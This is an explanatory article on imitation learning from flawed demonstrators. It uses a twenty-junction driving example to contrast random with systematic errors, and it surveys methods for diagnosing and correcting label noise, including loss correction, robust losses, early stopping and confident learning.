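# Learning from imperfect demonstrators: noisy labels, flawed demonstrations, and when a learner may overrule its mentor

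## Demonstrators that make mistakes, and what a learner can aim for

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, picks up a task from the behaviour of a person or another program, the demonstrator. Robots learn how firmly to grasp a wet cup this way, and language models learn to write from text that people wrote. The research literature mostly calls the demonstrator "the expert", and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define the field as learning from one or more "proficient agents". But real demonstrators make mistakes. Pilots overcorrect, chess players blunder, and a large language model that teaches a smaller one gets some answers wrong.

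People prefer showing to explaining because many skills are hard to describe. *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997) describes students who learned to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart. Two of them spent about a week writing their method as a control program. None of their versions completed the task, although a one-line formula from control engineering does. One of the two later recorded two of his own runs, taking care to balance cleanly, and a learning program used them to produce several controllers that worked.

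### A task with twenty junctions

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes a decision task as a loop. At each step the learner observes a *state*, the current situation, and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that measures how desirable the step was. One pass through the task from start to finish is a run (a "trajectory" or "episode" in textbooks), and the *horizon*, H, is the number of decisions in it.

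Suppose a driver must pass 20 junctions in a fixed order. Each junction has two exits, one right and one wrong. A wrong turn ends the run with no reward, and getting through all 20 earns a reward of 1. The state is the driver's current junction, the actions are the two exits, and H is 20. Junction 7 comes in two visibly different versions, such as one with a red sign and one with a green sign, so it counts as two states.

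A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s). Its quality, J(π), is the average total reward it collects, which in the junction task is the share of runs it finishes. The *value* of a state is the expected reward from there onwards under a given policy. For a driver who picks the right exit 95% of the time at every junction, the value at junction 20 is 0.95, the value at junction 11 is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, and the value at the start is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. For a driver who never errs, every junction has value 1, so value depends on the driver as well as the junction. A single action also has a value. At junction 20, the right exit is worth 1 and the wrong one 0.

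The best possible policy is the one with the highest J. Here it takes the right exit everywhere and finishes every run. A learner with access to the rewards could search for that policy by trial and error, as in reinforcement learning, but in the standard imitation setting the learner is given only a record of what the demonstrator did.

### What a demonstrator can give

The oldest kind of help is a stack of recorded runs, which a person can produce by steering the robot or the simulated vehicle directly. Behaviour cloning, a phrase that Bratko credits to the computer scientist Donald Michie, is ordinary supervised learning on such recordings. From M recorded pairs of state and action, the learner chooses the policy that minimises

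−(1/M) · Σ log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over the recorded pairs. The quantity is small when the policy gives high probability to what the demonstrator did. With plenty of data and a flexible enough policy, the minimum lies where π(a | s) equals the share of visits to state s on which the demonstrator chose action a. A demonstrator who goes left on 95 of 100 visits becomes a policy that goes left with probability 0.95. Santana notes that the method rests on the assumption that the demonstrator acts optimally, and nothing in the arithmetic checks that assumption.

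A demonstrator can also answer questions. In interactive imitation, the learner acts and the demonstrator says what it would have done in the states the learner reached. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines both arrangements. Offline, the learner receives a fixed number of recorded runs and must produce a policy with no further contact with the demonstrator. Online, the learner runs its current policy in each round, and after the run it collects the demonstrator's action at each state it visited. These answers matter because a close fit to the recordings does not guarantee success in use, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning. Success depends on whether the recordings cover the states the learner will meet. The learner's small errors can carry it into states that the demonstrator never visited, an effect called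 compounding error. In what follows, a *mentor* is a demonstrator that the learner can ask, or hand control to, while it acts.

An *advisor* teaches without having to perform the task, which is how *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2021) distinguishes advice from demonstration. Advice can be guidance about a future action or feedback on a past one. The narrowest guidance suggests exactly one action ("take the left exit"). *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) divides feedback into corrections, which tell the learner how to improve and may replace its action outright, and evaluations, which tell it only how well it did. How informative an evaluation is depends on the number of options. At a junction with two exits, a reliable "wrong" identifies the correct exit as surely as a suggestion would, but with ten exits it leaves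 nine possibilities.

When the demonstrator is a program, it can give the learner its full probabilities instead of the action it took. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use the term "knowledge distillation" only for this case. A learner that receives 95% and 5% directly does not need to estimate them from a hundred visits.

Mistakes can enter through any of these channels. A driver who thinks the wrong exit at the red sign is the right one will record it, recommend it, and praise a learner for taking it. A driver whose hand sometimes slips may well make fewer mistakes in comments than in demonstrations, but someone would have to check that for each driver.

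### Which version of the mentor counts

A promise that a learner will be "as good as its mentor" is unclear until someone specifies which version of the mentor counts. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis observe that the field is ambiguous about how closely a learner should match its expert, since some tasks require the exact path and others only the same result. They also say that how a program that merely mimics an expert could equal or beat it is a "common point of confusion". They answer that imitation does not in general aim to beat the expert, though some methods do. That answer is sound if the target is the demonstrator as it behaves, but there are two other targets, and much confusion comes from switching between them.

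The right target for predicting or simulating people is the demonstrator's actual behavior, mistakes included, but this is harder to learn than it looks. *Otter* (2026) is a model of human chess trained on 117 million online games. Its top prediction matched the human's move in 55% of 1.1 million test positions, but it systematically underpredicts blunders. The paper's explanation is that blunders are rare and so carry little weight in training. Taking only the most likely move must account for at least part of the effect, since a policy that matched the players' move frequencies would still sometimes blunder if moves were sampled from it. Underpredicting blunders is a defect in a sparring partner meant to make mistakes as people do.

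The *clean policy* is what the demonstrator would do without its slips. Sriraman and colleagues write the behaviour that the learner sees as a mixture:

observed policy = (1 − η) · clean policy + η · noise.

Here η is the noise rate, the probability that a given action is corrupted, and "noise" is the rule that picks the action when that happens. Sriraman and colleagues score a learner by its *regret*, J(clean policy) − J(learner), so when slips reduce reward, the learner is held to a higher standard than the demonstrator's observed performance. But recordings alone may not identify the clean policy, because different combinations of policy and noise can produce identical data. If a driver takes the wrong exit 5% of the time, η could be 0.05 with the corrupted action always the wrong exit, or 0.10 with the corrupted action chosen at random between the two exits, or zero with the driver intending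 to take the wrong exit one time in twenty. To resolve this, Sriraman and colleagues assume either that the learner knows η and the noise rule, or that the clean policy always picks the same action in the same state and the noise is not too heavy. Under the second assumption, the learner can conclude that the driver means to take the exit they usually take.

The *best possible policy* is defined by the reward alone. A learner with zero regret against the clean policy can still do worse than the best possible policy, because a demonstrator may intend the wrong thing. To close that gap, the learner needs information about the goal, or about how actions turn out, that a list of the demonstrator's choices does not supply.

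### Two mentors who finish 36% of their runs

Mentor A knows the road but is careless. At every junction, A has an independent 5% chance of taking the wrong exit, so A gets through all 20 junctions in 0.95^20 = 36% of runs. A's mistakes are *random errors*, meaning that they vary from one occasion to the next in the same situation.

Mentor B is never careless but has one false belief. B drives perfectly except when junction 7 has the red sign, when B always takes the wrong exit. The red sign appears in 64% of runs, so B's completion rate is also 36%. This is a *systematic error*, a mistake that happens every time a particular situation occurs.

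| What the learner matches | Runs finished, mentor A | Runs finished, mentor B |
|---|---|---|
| The mentor as it behaves | 36% | 36% |
| The mentor's clean policy | 100% | 36% |
| The best possible policy | 100% | 100% |

The 36% in the middle row follows from the mixture formula. At the red sign, B takes the right exit with probability zero. Since both terms of the mixture are at least zero and η is less than 1, the clean policy must never take that exit either, so by that definition B has not slipped at all. A guarantee that the learner will be as good as the mentor's clean policy therefore means 100% with A and 36% with B.

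Suppose a learner has recordings of a mentor and, in each state, takes the exit the mentor took most often. If the mentor is A, about 38 of 100 recorded runs reach junction 20 on average, and more reach each earlier junction. With a 5% chance of a wrong exit on each visit, the chance that at least half of 38 visits show a wrong exit is far below one in a billion, so the learner finishes every run. If the mentor is B, every recorded visit to the red sign shows the wrong exit. The learner copies it and finishes 36% of runs, whether it has a hundred recordings or a million. The recordings contain a hint, since all the runs with a red sign stop at junction 7, but behaviour cloning does not use information about where runs stop.

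*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves general versions of this for single decisions, assuming unlimited data. A model that reproduces its demonstrators' choice frequencies never beats the best of them, because its expected reward is the average of theirs. A model that leans towards the most likely choice acts as a majority vote, and it beats a single demonstrator who is optimal apart from mistakes spread uniformly at random. Mentor A is such a demonstrator, because a 10% chance of choosing an exit at random gives a 5% chance of choosing the wrong one.

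They then tested the idea on chess, where mistakes follow a less convenient pattern. They trained models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500, and made each model strongly favour its most likely move. The models from the 1000 and 1300 groups played at about 1500. The model from the 1500 group did not surpass its players, which Zhang and colleagues connect with a lack of diversity in its training games. Favouring the most likely move works like a vote among the players, so it removes the blunders on which they differ but keeps any that most of them share.

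Engineers had seen the same effect decades earlier. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, reviews an experiment in which three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times, producing about 90,000 recorded control actions. A program turned each pilot's recordings into decision rules and pruned the branches that rested on inconsistent examples. The autopilot flew very smoothly, without the pilots' spurious corrections, which Sammut calls the "clean-up effect". In a similar experiment with a simulated container crane, the learned controller outperformed the operator who had trained it. Both sets of rules coped badly with changes in the starting conditions or disturbances along the way. Bratko is more cautious about this line of work, noting that learned controllers had surpassed the people they copied in every domain studied,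 but only "occasionally", and that the methods gave no assurance that a given set of recordings would yield a working controller.

None of these successes would help a learner whose mentor is B. A and B both finish 36% of their runs, so a mentor's success rate doesn't show which kind it is. They differ in whether they repeat a mistake when they return to the same junction.

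## Telling random mistakes from systematic ones

Anyone training on mentor A or mentor B needs to know which one they have before they start, because more recordings help only with A.

### Four kinds of error

Researchers often describe mistakes in labelled data with a *noise transition matrix*, a table T whose entry T(i, j) is the probability that a person records answer j when the correct answer is i. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) sets out the usual versions. In the uniform version, with K possible answers and an error rate ε, the person gives the correct answer with probability 1 − ε and each of the K − 1 wrong answers with probability ε/(K − 1). In an answer-dependent version, the error probabilities vary across the table, because people confuse a truck with a car more readily than with a frog. In a situation-dependent version, one table is not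 enough, because the probabilities for a blurred truck differ from those for a sharp one.

| Kind of error | What the chance of a mistake depends on | A driver who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing | Takes the wrong exit on 5% of visits to every junction, as mentor A does |
| Answer-dependent | Which answer is correct | Misses 8% of left exits and 2% of right ones |
| Situation-dependent | The details of the case | Errs on 1% of clear days and 20% of foggy ones |
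| Systematic | The situation, which settles the matter | Always takes the wrong exit at the red sign, as mentor B does |

A systematic error is the extreme case of a situation-dependent error, in which the demonstrator makes a mistake every time in some state. A learner that copies the most frequent choice learns the wrong one at much lower error rates. If a driver choosing between two exits takes the wrong one on 60% of foggy visits, the learner will take the wrong exit in fog.

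B's error comes from a false belief, but missing information can have the same effect. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, trained policies to assign arriving patients to physicians by copying optimisation programs. One kind of program had full information, including future arrivals. Its choices made sense given that information, but a learner without it could not tell when to make them. Policies that copied programs designed to plan for several possible futures consistently did better.

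Habit is another cause of systematic mistakes, and equipment can create the habit. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), a study by a team that has collected more than 200,000 hours of robot demonstrations, describes an operator whose video feed lags behind the robot. The operator sees an overshoot late, waits, and then corrects it. The grasp succeeds, but the recording includes the pause and the correction.

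### Asking the same question twice

Suppose a trainer shows mentor A the same junction on two occasions and asks for the exit each time. The two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. The trainer sees only the agreement rate, a, and can work backwards from it. Let η be the chance of a slip that ends in the wrong exit. Then

a = (1 − η)² + η², so 2a − 1 = (1 − 2η)², and η = (1 − √(2a − 1))/2.

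With a = 0.905, the square root is 0.9 and η is 5%. This test is useful because nobody has to know the correct exit.

The estimate is rough unless the trainer asks many repeated questions. With 100, chance alone can move the estimate for mentor A between about 2% and 8%. The formula also assumes that the driver is equally careless everywhere. If a driver tosses a coin at two of the 20 junctions and never errs at the others, the true error rate is 5%, but the pooled agreement is 95%, and the formula gives 2.6%. Calculating the agreement separately for each junction avoids this problem. It does not remove the ambiguity in the square root's sign, because drivers who take the wrong exit 5% or 95% of the time both agree with themselves on 90.5% of questions.

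Mentor B agrees with itself every time. The formula gives an error rate of zero, and B fails 64% of its runs.

A trainer who asks people the same question twice also has to keep them from remembering their first answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes raters who compared pairs of texts and, after a substantial delay, saw some pairs again in reversed order. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. Reversing the order also exposes raters who favour whichever text comes first.

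Repeating a task after a long delay can reveal systematic changes in an expert's judgment. In Shvets (2026), *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments, gave each segment one of seven labels, and repeated the task months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently in every myth. Both readings went through much the same sequence of labels, but started one step apart. One reader and three texts are little evidence of how common such shifts are. But where they occur, the answers to a hundred questions asked in one afternoon all share the same shift, so averaging them does not remove it.

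### When a varying answer is not a slip

The repeat test measures how much a mentor's answers vary, but it doesn't show whether the mentor meant them to vary. Sriraman and colleagues give a small example in which no amount of data can answer that second question.

There is one state and one decision. The clean policy always picks the action a*, and with probability α a noise rule ν picks instead. Now choose any smaller noise rate η and consider a different mentor, whose clean policy picks a* with probability (1 − α)/(1 − η) and otherwise, with probability (α − η)/(1 − η), follows ν on purpose. Add noise at rate η to this second mentor, and the chance of following ν comes to

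(1 − η) · (α − η)/(1 − η) + η = α.

The two mentors now behave identically. One of them always means to pick a*, and the other sometimes means not to.

If a driver takes the wrong exit on 5% of visits and slips always lead there, the recordings fit any noise rate from 0 to 5%, and the clean policy's success rate depends heavily on which one is right. If all of the 5% is noise, the clean policy finishes every run. If the noise rate is 2%, the driver means to take the right exit 96.9% of the time, and the clean policy finishes 54% of runs. If there is no noise, it finishes 36%. Asking the driver live questions doesn't help, because the answers come from the same probabilities as the recordings. A trainer who knows η and ν can correct for them, but can't estimate both from these data.

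Sriraman and colleagues assume that the clean policy never varies and that the noise is limited. The noise rate is at most α, and the noise puts at most a share ρ of its weight on any single action. The intended action then appears on at least 1 − α of visits and any other action on at most αρ, so the intended action is the most frequent as long as α(1 + ρ) < 1. If slips always lead to the wrong exit, ρ is 1 and the noise rate has to stay below 50%. If a slip picks an exit at random, ρ is 0.5 and the limit is two thirds.

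These are assumptions about the mentor's intentions, and the trainer needs some reason to believe them. They are plausible for a teacher solving arithmetic problems but wrong for a driver who likes to alternate between two equally good routes.

### Comparing several demonstrators

Comparing B with A, who knows the road, would reveal the difference immediately. At the red sign, A takes the right exit on 95% of visits and B never does, so they agree only 5% of the time, although each is fairly consistent. Two drivers who both make random mistakes at A's rate would agree with each other on 90.5% of visits, as often as each agrees with themselves from one visit to another. So when two people agree with each other much less often than each agrees with themselves, they probably differ in a stable way, but this doesn't show which of them is wrong.

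The comparison fails when everyone holds the same false belief. Wei and colleagues' data can be used to measure how often that happens with real people. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images in ten categories. Three workers labelled each photograph. Each of the three sets of labels differed from the official one on 17% to 18% of photographs, and a majority vote cut this to 9.03%. If the mistakes had been independent and spread evenly across the wrong categories, the vote should have cut it to about 6%.

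Their figures also show how often all three workers made the same mistake. At least one worker was wrong on 40.21% of photographs, so all three were right on 59.79%. All three gave the same label on 60.27%, so they agreed on a wrong label for the difference, 0.48%, or about 240 photographs. If the workers had made mistakes independently and chosen wrong categories uniformly at random, there would be only three or four such photographs. Some of the 240 may be errors in the official labels. Either way, unanimous agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct than it would be if the workers' mistakes were independent.

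No worker saw the same photograph twice, so we cannot tell from these data whether a mistake was a slip or came from the worker's belief. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) presents a tool that combines each person's agreement with themselves and with others into a single reliability score. The score helps find careless people, but drivers who all shared B's belief and never slipped would get perfect scores.

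Agreement between annotators also varied with timing in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026). Pairs of people who labelled the same tweet within a minute of each other had a κ of 0.98, where κ measures agreement corrected for chance and 1 is perfect. When the labels came more than a day apart, κ was 33 points lower. The paper connects the long gaps with academic pressure on the annotators, so the delay may not be the cause. A κ of 0.98 is also high enough for tweet sentiment to raise doubts about whether the annotators worked independently.

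### Checking answers against outcomes

Repetition and comparison don't test whether the mentor's answers work, which is easy to check in the junction task. Of 100 runs with B, about 64 fail at junction 7 and the rest finish. With A, about 4 fail there, and the other failures are scattered along the road.

The outcomes don't establish that B's choice of exit caused the failures. Every run with a red sign fails, but B never tries the other exit on those runs. Perhaps the red sign marks a closed road and both exits fail. Someone would have to take the other exit at least once to find out, which may be easy in a simulator but risky on a real road.

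Judging demonstrations by outcome also misses mistakes that do not spoil the result. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* describes robot policies trained on demonstrations that contained detours. The policies reproduced about 90% of the extra path length but only 45% of the extra jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration), probably because jerky movements differ from one demonstration to the next and partly average out, while detours of the same shape recur. When 80% of the training data contained detours, the robot took 29% longer to do the task. The paper therefore recommends accepting demonstrations based on path efficiency, continuity and duration as well as success.

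A demonstration's duration is an imperfect guide to its quality. Novice operators are slower than experts, make more errors and move less steadily, according to *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026). But in *Smooth Operator* (2026), a study of software that maps human hand movements onto robot hands, people who had to rotate a cube in the palm without dropping it often chose a series of slow, tiny movements. Filtering out slow demonstrations would therefore discard careful ones as well as clumsy ones.

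### Seeing where the errors cluster

The last test sorts the signs of error found by the other tests by situation. Wei and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10. They split the photographs in each true category into five groups of similar images and compared the workers' mistakes across the groups. If mistakes depended only on the correct answer, the pattern of mistakes should be similar in every group. The patterns differed, and the probability of differences that large under that assumption was about 10⁻³⁶. With 50,000 photographs even a small effect would be statistically significant, but this one also affected accuracy. An ordinary network trained on the human labels scored 4 to 9 percentage points lower than one trained on artificial mistakes with the same average confusion rates. On a similar collection with 100 categories, the difference was only 1.2 points.

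That larger collection also contains errors that look systematic. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label people gave was wrong. In other cases, it is arguable whether people made a mistake. When shown a man holding a flatfish, they tended to answer "man", while the official label was "flatfish".

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, asked whether errors cluster by item, by person or by occasion. Four people judged whether one sentence follows from another for 500 pairs of sentences, and two months later reviewed the pooled answers without knowing whose they were. The researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error. The variation between items was about six times the variation between people, and the variation between the two rounds was smaller still, so most of the identifiable pattern in the errors came from which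 sentences people were judging. Ambiguous pairs had nine times the odds of an error, but some of that link is automatic because the ambiguity measure was derived from the same annotations.

The result reversed when an error was defined as an answer that its own author later rejected. Variation between items nearly vanished and variation between people was large, though the second estimate is shaky because it rests on four people. Still, the definition of an error matters a great deal when diagnosing a mentor. Measuring against consensus counts any mistake the whole group shares as correct, while measuring against a person's own later judgment misses any mistake they still believe in, so B would pass.

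Sorting by situation also works only for recorded features. Suppose the recordings of B leave out the colour of the sign. Junction 7 now looks like a single state in which B takes the wrong exit on 64% of visits. Two visits drawn at random agree 0.64² + 0.36² = 54% of the time, and the repeat formula gives a slip rate of 36%. B never slips, but a trainer would conclude that B means to take the wrong exit and often fails to through carelessness. A learner that infers goals from behaviour might even mistake the pattern for a preference.

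The same problem occurs in robot data. *Hidden Variables* reports training a robot on tasks where the operator had to choose which arm to use. When operators relied on cues that the robot's cameras had not recorded, the trained policy chose the correct arm half the time, no better than chance. When the demonstrations included the operator searching for the object using only what the robot could see, the policy chose correctly every time.

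## Training on noisy labels when each decision stands alone

One wrong turn ended the run in the junction task, but a wrong answer in ordinary classification loses one mark and leaves the next question unchanged. Suppose mentor A labels each photograph of a junction once, as "left" or "right" for the correct exit, and is still wrong 5% of the time. With only one label per photograph, the learner can't take a majority vote on each one, so it has to pool evidence across photographs. It can do that if some rule, such as "take the exit nearer the taller post", gives the right answer for all of them.

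### Why the best-fitting rule beats its labels

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) studies a learner choosing among N candidate rules, one of which is correct. The labeller flips each label independently with probability η, where η is below one half. The learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

A rule that is wrong on a fraction d of cases disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round. Its expected disagreement rate is

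d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees with the labels at rate η. Every other rule disagrees more often. With mentor A, the correct rule disagrees with 5% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong on 10% of junctions disagrees with 14%. So the learner can learn a rule that makes no mistakes, even though 5% of its labels are wrong.

Chance can hide the difference in a small sample. To rule out every candidate with an error above ε, the learner has to detect a gap of s = ε(1 − 2η). A standard bound on random fluctuations then shows that

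m = (2/s²) · ln(2N/δ)

labels are enough to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. Because s is squared, noise multiplies the number of labels by 1/(1 − 2η)². With 1,000 candidate rules, a tolerated error of 10% and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives:

| Labels flipped | Factor 1/(1 − 2η)² | Labels that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | about 2,600 |
| 20% | 2.8 | about 5,900 |
| 40% | 25 | about 53,000 |

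Without noise, a simpler argument shows that about 100 labels are enough. Much of the increase to 2,600 comes from the proof, which gives a bound that grows with 1/ε². Angluin and Laird report that Laird later found a bound that grows with 1/ε.

The learner doesn't have to know η in advance. It can use the lowest disagreement rate on the list as an estimate, because the correct rule disagrees with the labels at rate η on average. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is harder. Angluin and Laird prove that it is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large cases, even when each rule is only a list of features that must all be present. For some families of rules, they give a fast method that tests the parts of a rule separately.

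The independence of the flips matters more than their number. Angluin and Laird cite a result by Kearns and Li for an adversary who can choose a fraction of the examples. For a very wide range of rule families, no learner can get its error down to ε if that fraction is ε or more. Given enough labels, a learner can reach 10% error when 40% of the labels are flipped at random, but not when an adversary chooses 10% of the examples.

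The method can also fail when the chance of a flipped label depends on the situation. Angluin and Laird give a small example, which can be adapted to junctions. "Left" is correct everywhere. Fog covers 10% of the photographs, and the labeller gets 60% of those wrong and 48% of the rest. The correct rule therefore disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, which is less than half. But the rule "right in fog, left otherwise" disagrees with only 47.2%, so the method chooses it. More labels make this mistake more likely.

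The failure comes from the 60% flip rate, which is above one half. If p is the probability that "left" is correct for a photograph, and η(x) is the flip rate for photographs of that type, the observed share of "left" labels differs from one half by (1 − 2η(x))(p − ½). When η(x) is below one half, this difference has the same sign as p − ½, so a model flexible enough to treat each situation separately still finds the right answers. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) analyses noise of this general kind and also assumes a rich enough class of models. A more limited model has to compromise between situations, and the noise distorts the compromise. If 40% of labels are flipped in fog and 5% elsewhere, a mistake on a foggy photograph adds 0.2 to the expected disagreements with the labels and a mistake on a clear one adds 0.9, so the model gives up accuracy in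 fog.

### When one kind of answer flips more often

Now suppose that the labeller's errors are answer-dependent. Call "left" the positive answer, and let the labeller flip 30% of true positives (ρ₊ = 0.3) and 10% of true negatives (ρ₋ = 0.1). The chance of seeing a positive label on a photograph is

(1 − ρ₊)p + ρ₋(1 − p) = 0.6p + 0.1.

The probability that the observed label is "left" rises steadily with p, so the noise doesn't change the order of the photographs from least to most likely "left". As *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) points out, the only remaining difficulty is where to put the cut-off. A learner that fits the observed labels perfectly and cuts at one half answers "left" only when p exceeds two thirds, so it gets the cases between one half and two thirds wrong. Cutting at an observed probability of 0.4 fixes this.

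Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove this threshold result and also derive a correction to the training itself. Training minimises a *loss*, a number that is small when a prediction suits its label. Write ℓ₊ for the loss of a prediction if the label is positive and ℓ₋ if it is negative. The aim is to find replacement losses, L₊ for an observed positive and L₋ for an observed negative, whose average over the random flips equals the loss on the true label:

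(1 − ρ₊)L₊ + ρ₊L₋ = ℓ₊ (the true label is positive)

(1 − ρ₋)L₋ + ρ₋L₊ = ℓ₋ (the true label is negative)

Solving the pair gives

L₊ = [(1 − ρ₋)ℓ₊ − ρ₊ℓ₋] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

L₋ = [(1 − ρ₊)ℓ₋ − ρ₋ℓ₊] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

If 30% of positive labels and 10% of negative labels are flipped, the corrected loss is 1.5ℓ₊ − 0.5ℓ₋ for an observed positive and 1.17ℓ₋ − 0.17ℓ₊ for an observed negative, where ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ are the ordinary losses for positive and negative labels. A true positive keeps its label 70% of the time, so its average corrected loss is 0.7(1.5ℓ₊ − 0.5ℓ₋) + 0.3(1.17ℓ₋ − 0.17ℓ₊) = ℓ₊, up to rounding. The corrected loss is unbiased, so with enough data, minimising it on noisy labels amounts to minimising the ordinary loss on clean ones.

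Correcting for the noise adds variability. In the error bound of Natarajan and colleagues, the sampling-error term grows by a factor of (1 + |ρ₊ − ρ₋|)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), which is 2 in the example. That term typically shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the learner needs about four times as many labels to offset the increase. When both rates equal η, the factor is 1/(1 − 2η), and its square is Angluin and Laird's multiplier.

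In their experiments, the corrected loss kept accuracy above 90% on an artificial data set with two features and 40% of labels flipped. On Heart, a standard real data set of 270 records, accuracy was 83% with 20% of labels flipped and 57% with 40% flipped. Always guessing the more common answer would be right about 56% of the time.

### Estimating the flip rates

The correction needs ρ₊ and ρ₋, and *Peer Loss Functions* (2019), which aims to train without them, calls this requirement the bottleneck for using such methods in practice. One way to estimate the two rates is from the formula for the observed labels. Since 0.6p + 0.1 cannot fall below 0.1, the smallest share of positive labels found in any situation is an upper bound on ρ₋, and it equals ρ₋ if some situation is certainly negative. Likewise, the smallest share of negative labels, 30%, equals ρ₊ if some situation is certainly positive.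 Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, build their estimate on this bound. The estimate is too high when no situation is certain. If even the most obvious "right" exit has a 10% chance of being "left", the estimate of ρ₋ is 16% instead of 10%.

Another way to estimate the flip rate is to have someone trustworthy recheck a sample of the labels, as *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018) does. If a labeller flips 30% of true positives, rechecking 100 true positives gives an estimate of that rate that is typically off by 4 or 5 percentage points.

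Errors in the estimated noise rates affect the correction only if they change the difference between the two rates, because the corrected cut-off on the observed scale is (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2. If the true rates are ρ₊ = 30% and ρ₋ = 10%, estimates of 40% and 20% still give the correct cut-off of 0.4. Estimates of 20% and 20% give 0.5, the same as no correction. Swapping the true rates gives 0.6, so the learner answers "left" only when p exceeds 83%, which is worse than making no correction.

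Natarajan and colleagues shifted the assumed noise rates by 10 to 40 points in tests on six data sets. Accuracy mostly stayed close to what the true rates gave, though it fell as the shift grew. This is only limited reassurance, because the true rates in that test were equal, and if both assumed rates moved in the same direction, the cut-off did not change.

### Networks that can memorise their labels

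Angluin and Laird's argument assumes the learner chooses from a limited list of rules. A large neural network can fit almost any pattern of labels, including every mistake in the training set, so that it disagrees with none of the labels. Training it to the lowest possible loss therefore risks memorising the wrong labels.

The corrected loss doesn't prevent this, and can make it worse. With the usual logarithmic loss, ℓ₋ grows without limit as the network becomes certain that a photograph is positive, so 1.5ℓ₊ − 0.5ℓ₋ falls without limit. The network can therefore keep lowering its training loss by becoming more certain of whatever labels it was given. Patrini and colleagues, in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), call this version *backward correction* and say its large, unequal coefficients make networks harder to train. Their alternative, *forward correction*, changes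 the prediction instead of the loss. If the network gives "left" an 80% chance, forward correction computes the chance of seeing a "left" label, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 58%, and compares that with the observed label. The loss can't fall below zero, but the network can still memorise the labels.

In their experiments, corrected networks scored a few percentage points below networks trained on clean labels, while uncorrected networks could lose 40 points or more to corruption. Forward correction often did better than backward. But on CIFAR-100, the 100-category counterpart of CIFAR-10 with only 500 photographs per category, errors in the estimated flip rates eliminated most of the gain. The researchers left open whether their method could handle flips that depend on the individual image.

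A *robust loss* works without knowledge of the flip rates. Let ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ be the losses a prediction incurs under a positive and a negative label, and suppose they sum to a constant C for every prediction, as they do if the loss is 1 minus the probability given to the label. If the labeller flips every label with probability η < 1/2, the average loss on a true positive is (1 − η)ℓ₊ + η(C − ℓ₊) = (1 − 2η)ℓ₊ + ηC. The noise shrinks the loss and adds a constant, so the best prediction stays the same. This holds only when both labels flip at the same rate. If positives flip 30% of the time and negatives 10%, the same calculation gives 0.4ℓ₊ for true positives and 0.8ℓ₋ for true negatives, plus constants, so errors on negatives count double and the cut-off moves back to two thirds.

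Other methods rely on networks tending to reach a small loss on examples that fit a common pattern before they fit isolated wrong labels. *Early stopping* ends training before the network fits those wrong labels. The trainer can choose when to stop using held-out labels that are also noisy, at least when the flips are uniform. With 20% flipped, a model that is right 90% of the time agrees with 74% of the held-out labels and one that is right 95% of the time agrees with 77%, so agreement peaks when accuracy does. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes related methods that pick out small-loss examples during training. In Co-teaching, for instance, two networks each choose small-loss examples to train the other.

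*Confident Learning* (Northcutt and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that finds suspect labels and removes them before the final training. A model predicts the label of each example without having trained on that example. For each label, the method averages the model's confidence in that label over the examples that carry it. If photographs labelled "left" average 70% for "left", then a photograph labelled "right" that gets 80% for "left" counts as a probable mistake. The method counts these cases for each pair of labels to estimate how often the labeller confuses the two. Northcutt and colleagues used it to find label errors in widely used datasets, including ImageNet (photographs), MNIST (handwritten digits) and Amazon reviews, and models trained on the cleaned data performed better.

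All of these methods treat unusual labels as suspect, which is a good assumption with mentor A but a bad one with mentor B. Suppose B labels three quarters of the red-sign photographs and A labels the rest, so that 76% of those labels are wrong. The network learns B's answer early because it is the common pattern. A's correct labels then have large losses, so small-loss selection skips them and confident learning flags them for removal. Cleaning raises the share of wrong labels on these photographs from 76% to nearly 100%. The same would happen with the pine trees in CIFAR-100, whose most common label from paid workers was wrong. Early stopping can also miss rare but correctly labelled cases, because they take long to learn and training may stop before the network learns them.

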